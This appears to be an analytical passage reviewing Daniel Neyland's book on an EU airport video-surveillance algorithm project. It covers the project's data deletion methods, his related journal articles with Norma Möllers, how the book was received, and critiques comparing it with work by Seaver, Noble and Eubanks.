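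The book and the official record differ on deletion, perhaps because they describe different stages of the work. According to the final summary on CORDIS, the log generator certified that files had been erased correctly, whereas Neyland describes a log full of partial failures. In the summary, the partners also outline a second method that used three storage drives. Two drives would take turns recording for 24 hours each. While one recorded, the system would copy the relevant frames from the other to a third, permanent drive, then erase the whole of the resting drive with a command built into the hardware. The oldest footage on a recording drive would therefore last between 24 and 48 hours. This method could avoid orphan frames on the recording drives, because the system would have to find only the relevant frames, not every irrelevant one. Neyland mentions that the project initially lacked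 solid-state drives but planned to move to them, so the partners may have devised the three-drive method after the tests he describes. The summary includes no test results for this method.

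## How other scholars received the book

Neyland had already published much of the book's material, including the luggage detector and the orphan frames, in three journal articles. Responses to his argument may therefore cite an article instead of the book. The articles also contain some evidence and theory that he later left out of the book or replaced.

### The three articles

*Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System*, Neyland's article in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, covers much of the same ground as the book's third chapter. It is the article to cite for the link between account-ability and accountability. It is also the source of the phrase "distributed witnessing", his name for bringing several views of the system before the ethics board. Neyland acknowledges comments on the article from Governing Algorithms, a 2013 conference in New York.

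In the article's conclusion, Neyland concedes that studying account-ability "did nothing on its own to address questions of accountability". The board took money, time and effort to run, and anyone who wants to use his method would need to set up a similar one.

Neyland makes the argument about power most fully in *Algorithmic IF … THEN rules and the conditions and consequences of power* (2016), an article he wrote with the sociologist Norma Möllers. They argue that an algorithm's power is an effect of "associations", meaning the people, equipment and resources that have to hold together before anything happens. They wrote the article for a special issue of *Information, Communication & Society* on the social power of algorithms, and set out to question that idea.

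The article's second case is a German surveillance project that Möllers observed. Its partners included computer scientists, lawyers and police officers, and they wanted software to recognise dangerous behaviour and alert the operators in time to intervene. The team could attach its cameras only with strings, and placed foam behind them to protect the building's columns. The cameras shook, so the software registered their movement as movement in the hall and tracked every pixel. Builders also changed the pattern of the floor tiles a few days before a demonstration.

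At the demonstration, a professor took a painting from its easel in the middle of the hall while funders, police officers and industry representatives watched the screen for an alarm. No alarm appeared. One of the researchers told them that this was also a chance to see work in progress. The computer scientists later suggested that an error as small as a missing hyphen in a message between two components could cause such a failure.

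Neyland and Möllers also report that the software found the bag in the staged luggage demonstration at the airport. They call this a "contained effect" because the team had turned one small part of the airport into something like a laboratory. The team could then blame future failures on the low ceilings, poor lighting and old cameras at other airports. The German team later held a second demonstration under similarly controlled conditions. The two cases make it less likely that Neyland's project was unusually unlucky, although both concern research prototypes.

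*Something and Nothing*, Neyland's article in a special issue of *Science & Technology Studies* on numbers, covers deletion and the search for investors. Neyland organises it around "qualculation", which combines quality and calculation. Michel Callon and John Law divide qualculation into three steps, in which people separate some things from their surroundings and put them in a common space, relate them to one another, and extract a result, such as a ranking or a decision. The luggage software separated objects from the background, compared suitcases with people and produced an alert. Neyland finds the same steps in the coordinators' forecasts.

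In the book's last chapter, Neyland retells the story of the forecasts, often in the same words, but analyses it as performativity. He cites Donald MacKenzie's distinction between a weak form of performativity, in which people merely use an economic model or set of figures, and stronger forms, in which using it changes the market or makes the market more like the model. The coordinators used growth forecasts, but without an investor who acted on them, there is evidence only for the weak form, which is a difficulty for this analysis. Neyland also mentions critics who think scholars of performativity accept market participants' terms too readily. He largely avoids this fault, since he points out that the coordinators left the technical results out of their report.

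### Reviews and later uses

A brief search found no review of the book in an academic journal, but it could easily have missed one. A lack of reviews would not show what scholars thought of the book, and neither would a citation count, because scholars also cite work that they reject or have barely read.

EPIC, an organisation for people who practise ethnography in industry, includes the 2016 article on accountability in its annotated *Lowrie Tutorial Bibliography* (2023). The entry calls the article an "excellent case study" and recommends it for showing both the social side of data ethics and how ethnographers might usefully engage with it. However, it also says the project implemented facial recognition, which the team had ruled out. The mistake matters because identifying individuals raises different ethical problems from detecting that someone is there. The entry praises the collaboration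 between an ethnographer and engineers but does not assess Neyland's claims about power.

Jaton and Vinck treat the algorithmic drama as a loop that renews itself, and they argue that machine learning has strengthened it. Their argument extends the idea beyond Neyland's main example, which is a set of rules that anyone can read.

The same search found no published critic of the book, but its argument invites some obvious objections.

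### Whether a failed prototype can explain working systems

The surveillance system never became part of the airport's daily work, but some of the ways that the systems in Neyland's introduction affect people depend on regular use. For example, he describes American police software that sends officers to neighbourhoods with many past arrests. The officers make more arrests there, which makes the neighbourhoods look more dangerous the next time the software runs. A prototype that nobody relies on cannot produce this loop, so even a perfect description of the airport tests would not reveal it.

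Neyland accepts part of this objection when he says that the luggage case does not directly explain other algorithms. He and Möllers also leave it to future researchers to find out what trouble looks like in systems that people accept as "working".

Neyland and Möllers also study failures because a failure makes it easier to see what a system depends on. When the cameras shook, it was clear that the German software needed them to keep still. A working system has similar needs, but people seldom notice them while they are met. Neyland and Möllers call these needs "associational dependencies" and trace several of them. For example, the software could not classify objects without a map of the building, and the team could not make a reliable map while the building kept changing. A researcher could use such a list to check who maintains each condition in a system already in use.

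This is a good defence of failure as a way to find out what a system needs, but failure is less helpful for finding out what the system does to people after an organisation adopts it. Neyland's examples also suggest that accuracy may not decide which systems organisations adopt. He notes that large employers use software to sift job applications because it is fast and cheap, even though they collect little data on whether it makes the right decisions. The project's coordinators similarly hoped that investors would accept legal compliance in place of technical results. An inaccurate system can evidently become part of everyday life if its buyers want something other than accuracy, but the project's prototype never reached that stage, so it cannot show how often this happens.

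### Secret and machine-learned systems

Neyland got access because his earlier research on surveillance had led the coordinator to invite him, and the project paid for his work on the understanding that the other partners would not shape his results. A company that profits from keeping its software secret has little reason to make such an offer. Möllers's case is weak evidence about such companies, because the German government funded the project she studied.

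Other research offers some evidence that commercial systems also depend on ordinary work, and that researchers can sometimes gain access to it. Seaver (2018), in *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, describes how people at a company adjusted the software that chose songs for its listeners. An employee called Brad might enter a favourite artist and decide that the resulting stream of music was no good. Versions that seemed plausible went to the whole company for comment and to small groups of users as a test. If those users listened less, a manager could withdraw the change, and if they seemed to like it, the company released it to everyone.

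Seaver concludes that a moment of human response holds together every part of such a system, which is close to Neyland's view. However, a music service is fairly easy to study. Companies that score borrowers or sell software to the police have more to lose by letting in an observer, and access to one kind of company does not guarantee access to another.

Machine learning poses a different difficulty because a learned system may have no short list of rules to print. Neyland and Möllers describe how Marco, a computer scientist on the German project, showed Möllers a program from his other work that estimated people's age and gender. He explained that the computer learned which features to look for. The program classified Möllers, a woman in her mid-twenties, as a man in his mid-forties. Marco opened the code, said that it looked pretty good and wondered aloud why it didn't work.

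They use the episode to show how much programming consists of tinkering. It also supports Neyland's claim that reading code is not enough, because the program's developer read the code and still could not immediately explain the error. But an ethnographer sitting beside Marco would not have known the reason either. The ethnographer could record the work around the program, such as who chose the training pictures, how many errors the team would tolerate and what it did after finding one. These facts matter for accountability, and most of them are not in the code. Neyland's approach can therefore be useful for studying machine-learned systems, though some questions about their behaviour would still require technical tests.

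### Inequality and harm

Safiya Noble and Virginia Eubanks focus their books on the people whom algorithms harm. Jenny Davis reviewed both books, along with one by Taina Bucher, in Cyborgology's *Algorithms Everywhere* (2018), a few months before Neyland's book appeared. In *Algorithms of Oppression*, Noble starts from a Google search for "Black girls" that returned results that had little to do with the interests of Black children. She explains how Google's commercial interests combine with assumptions about race, class and gender to maintain stereotypes and treat white people as the norm.

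In *Automating Inequality*, Eubanks studies Indiana's welfare system, services for homeless people in Los Angeles and child protection in Pennsylvania. She describes people who lost their health care and families who unjustly lost their children. She compares the systems to 19th-century poorhouses and argues that these "digital poorhouses" do more to entrench poverty than to relieve it.

Neyland's research contains nothing comparable. Passengers appear mostly as shapes in the video, and the members of the ethics board speak for them. Neyland explains in detail how the software found the edges of a suitcase, but not which passengers guards would have questioned.

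Neyland and Möllers begin to reply to this. They say they share other researchers' concerns about discrimination, and they do not deny that algorithms help produce unequal consequences. In their view, inequality is what needs explaining, and the explanation lies in the everyday work that sustains it.

That is a fair answer to someone who blames only the algorithm, but Noble and Eubanks do not. According to Davis, both resist the idea that technology determines social outcomes and examine code together with institutions and politics. They differ from Neyland mainly in where they start. Eubanks could trace harm back to the systems that contributed to it, so she knew which effects needed explaining. Neyland was present before anyone had been harmed and could sometimes influence the design. For instance, he suggested the 24-hour limit on keeping irrelevant video, citing Italian data protection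 principles.

The reply is less convincing about the kind of inequality that Neyland and Möllers trace. They use "asymmetry" to mean the division between relevant and irrelevant video, and so between people whom operators can ignore and people who may need a closer look. This is a real difference in treatment, but it does not show whether the software picks out some social groups more than others. When they explain the errors in the airport test, they discuss camera angles, changing light and different kinds of flooring.

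Technical errors like these can still affect some people more than others. A model of a person's likely height and width may suit a standing adult better than someone in a wheelchair, and the recent French trials included software that sometimes classified homeless people as abandoned objects. Neyland's method is well suited to tracing such an error to the model or camera that caused it. The question he takes from Latour, about what a device requires of the people who encounter it, could also reveal such errors if the researcher asks it separately about different groups.
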